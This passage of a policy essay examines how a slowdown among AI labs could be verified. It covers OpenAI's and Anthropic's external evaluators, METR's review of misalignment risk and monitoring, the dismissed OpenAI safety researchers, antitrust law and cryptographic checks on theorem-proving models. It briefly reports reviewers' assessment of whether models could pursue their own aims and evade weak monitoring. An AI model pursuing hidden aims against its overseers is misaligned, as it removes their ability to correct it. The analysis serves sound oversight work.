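Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access, but Transluce accepts no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Because of these rights, readers will at least know what the evaluators could not examine.

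In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by December 4, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

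Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but said that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. The episode is a fair test of the Race to the Top. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within a day, but two months later it delivered much less than promised.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of how much a reviewer's level of access matters. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from the models it had by July 15, including an internal model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers worked only from the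 internal version of the report, before METR had its new access. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess, published on October 20, was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

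METR had much more access for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. NPR reported that METR's work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development had alarmed others in the field.

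These reviews are encouraging for anyone hoping to verify a slowdown. METR publicly disagreed with the company it was reviewing on a question closely related to how fast a lab's capabilities grow, which is what a slowdown would limit. But both reviews describe models from July, and a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise would want to know what Anthropic was training the week it made that decision.

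A slowdown would also require evaluators to do a different job. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes between evaluating the risk from AI and restraining its development. So far, the embedded teams have mostly evaluated risk, by looking for bad behaviour in models the lab shows them. To confirm that a lab had slowed down, they would need a complete record of its training runs and its use of computing power. They would also need to be free to tell rivals about models that exist only inside the company, which OpenAI's agreement with Transluce forbids.

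It also matters what the labs ask evaluators to judge. Under one popular proposal, a lab must convince outside auditors that a model is safe, and stop if it can't. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argued that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore rely on loose judgement, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. Westover compared stopping only once a model looks dangerous to driving at a cliff and braking near the edge. The comparison applies equally to Alexander's second choice, in which labs race until the last moment.

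A limit on the computing power a lab uses for AI research would be easier to check, because evaluators would not have to decide whether a model is safe. If labs agreed to spend at most 30% of their computing power on making models more capable, evaluators could use job records to add up the computing power spent on that work and compare it with the total. Labs and evaluators would still argue over which jobs count, since work on a product can also improve the model behind it.

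*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concluded that it is not. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR had disclosed these ties itself, and also that it shared a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges thought an accountant with such connections would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its two reviews, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that it would approve whatever Anthropic did. The point about authority still stands. A lab that planned to break an agreement could first dismiss its evaluators, although rivals would notice and could infer why.

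### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Evaluators who can't see everything depend on employees to tell them where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made employees more cautious about doing so. On October 9, 2026, the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

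The three fired researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

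Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right. A company may have good reason to punish someone for passing on secrets, even to an evaluator it works with, and OpenAI may have found something it can't describe in public. But an employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, and may avoid them all, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

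When OpenAI announced its assessors five weeks later, it included a procedure for discussions with employees. That is an improvement if it tells staff what they may say. But if employees need approval before talking to an evaluator, or the evaluator has to inform the company, those with the most serious information take the greatest risk by sharing it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers, but a nonprofit evaluator is neither. An agreement to slow down would need to let any employee report a secret training run directly to the evaluators without the company learning who reported it.

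### When rivals agree to make less

Even labs that trusted each other might break the law by agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. If the only three bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, the price goes up. American courts treat an agreement that only limits output as illegal, without asking whether it also did some good. For more complicated agreements, such as shared technical standards, they weigh how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps. Companies that break the law can face large fines, their executives can go to prison, and customers who sue can recover three times their losses.

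AI labs compete largely by releasing better models. If they agreed to improve them more slowly, customers would get weaker models than they would under competition, possibly at higher prices. A court might not treat this exactly like the bakers' agreement, because the labs could still sell as much access to their existing models as they liked. But it would be an agreement not to compete on quality, and the labs would have to defend it.

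Safety is a weaker defence than one might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let companies justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Labs defending a slowdown would have to argue something very similar, that competition makes them careless.

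Authorities have also taken action against rivals for slowing down their technology together. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Regulators should be more sympathetic to AI labs, because the labs would be holding back something they consider dangerous rather than something that protects the public. Competition law would still apply to their agreement, though.

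A lab that pauses by itself breaks no antitrust law, but it has to be careful how it describes the pause. In 2010 the truck-rental company U-Haul settled a case with the US Federal Trade Commission, which had accused its chairman of using a call with investors to invite a competitor to raise prices. A lab that publicly offers to stop if its rivals stop is also inviting competitors to restrict what they sell, although a regulator would probably be slower to object when the purpose is safety.

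Government encouragement doesn't solve the antitrust problem either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The president's signature on the White House Accord therefore doesn't create an antitrust exemption. But the Accord asks for safety controls and common standards, which are much less likely to cause legal trouble than a limit on progress.

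The labs have several legal ways to get the government involved:

- They can lobby together for a law. US courts protect this even when the law would restrict competition, so the employees' open letter and the companies' support for it carry little antitrust risk.
- They can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer would reassure them, but it would not stop customers from suing, or a later administration from changing its mind.
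- They can make a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if the government sponsors and supervises the agreement. The government used this in 2020 to coordinate supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.
- They can ask Congress for an exemption, or for a law that imposes the slowdown directly.

Amodei favours a law requiring both embedded evaluators and the waiting period for new models. If every lab had to wait equally long, the labs would not need to agree on anything, and obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Amodei also wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with AI legislation.

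An exemption for an agreement the labs wrote themselves would be riskier. The leading companies could choose a limit that suited them, such as one that allowed their current models and stopped a smaller competitor from catching up. They could also share plans and prices at meetings that were supposed to be about safety. These are the usual reasons for distrusting cartels, and they apply even if the labs are sincerely worried. A government could reduce the danger by making the exemption temporary, publishing the terms, and allowing the labs to discuss only the limit and how to check compliance.

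The labs' record so far gives little reason to let them write and police the rules alone. When OpenAI gave its assessors less access than Altman had promised, it faced criticism but no penalty. It also decides which further requests to grant. A regulator with the power to demand records would not have to rely on a lab's goodwill, though it might struggle to hire people who understood the records.

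### Proving theorems during a slowdown

Labs could slow down and still compete for credit. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Alexander's blog, a supporter of a pause explains that it would affect only the training of new models, and that people could go on using existing ones. The labs' own mathematicians could too. Most of OpenAI's October papers were cheap to produce, so a lab that trained no new models for a year could still attempt thousands of problems and announce what it had solved.

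This would relieve some of the pressure on an agreement, because researchers could still make discoveries under their own names and the company would have something to show investors. It would also reduce the temptation to train in secret to prove one famous theorem. In the earlier example, where the chance to prove such a theorem could lead a lab to break the agreement, the lab would keep to it if it had at least a 30% chance of getting the proof first with its existing models.

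The relief would be greatest if the labs started with models of similar strength. If one lab had just finished a much better model when training stopped, it would spend months winning most of the contests for credit, and the others would have no permitted way to catch up until the slowdown ended.

A surprising proof could also make rivals suspect that a lab was cheating. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 10% chance that Anthropic is secretly training a stronger model, and Anthropic then proves a famous conjecture. If OpenAI thinks the chance of such a proof was 50% with secret training and 10% without it, it should now put the chance of secret training at about 36%. It would then be only about 64% sure that Anthropic was keeping to the agreement. In the earlier stag hunt, a lab needed to be more than 80% sure of its rival, so OpenAI would go back to racing, even though Anthropic had probably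 done nothing wrong.

Anthropic could prevent this by showing which model had found the proof. When the slowdown began, each lab could give evaluators a cryptographic fingerprint of every model it had. After a famous result, the evaluators would check that the model in the lab's records matched one of those fingerprints, and that the records covered the whole search. They could also rerun the model on the problem, which would be practical for most of the October results but not for a search as expensive as the Navier-Stokes one. A model might not find the same proof twice, so the original records would usually be better evidence.

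Some ways of competing for theorems would speed up AI itself. Each checked proof can serve as training material for the next model, since reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a computer can mark. Staff would also learn to organise thousands of agents better, a skill just as useful for AI research. A lab could stop training completely and still come out of the slowdown ready to train a model much better at mathematics than its earlier ones. To prevent this, the agreement would have to limit how labs later used the records of their searches, and that limit would be difficult to enforce once training resumed.

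A simpler rule would be for labs to compete only with models that outsiders can also use, much as the mathematicians' advisory group asked in September. Anyone who doubted where a proof came from could then try the same model on the same problem, and university mathematicians would have a fair chance of finding the proof first. OpenAI rejected the group's request when it had nothing to gain by accepting, but it might accept if Anthropic offered to follow the same rule.
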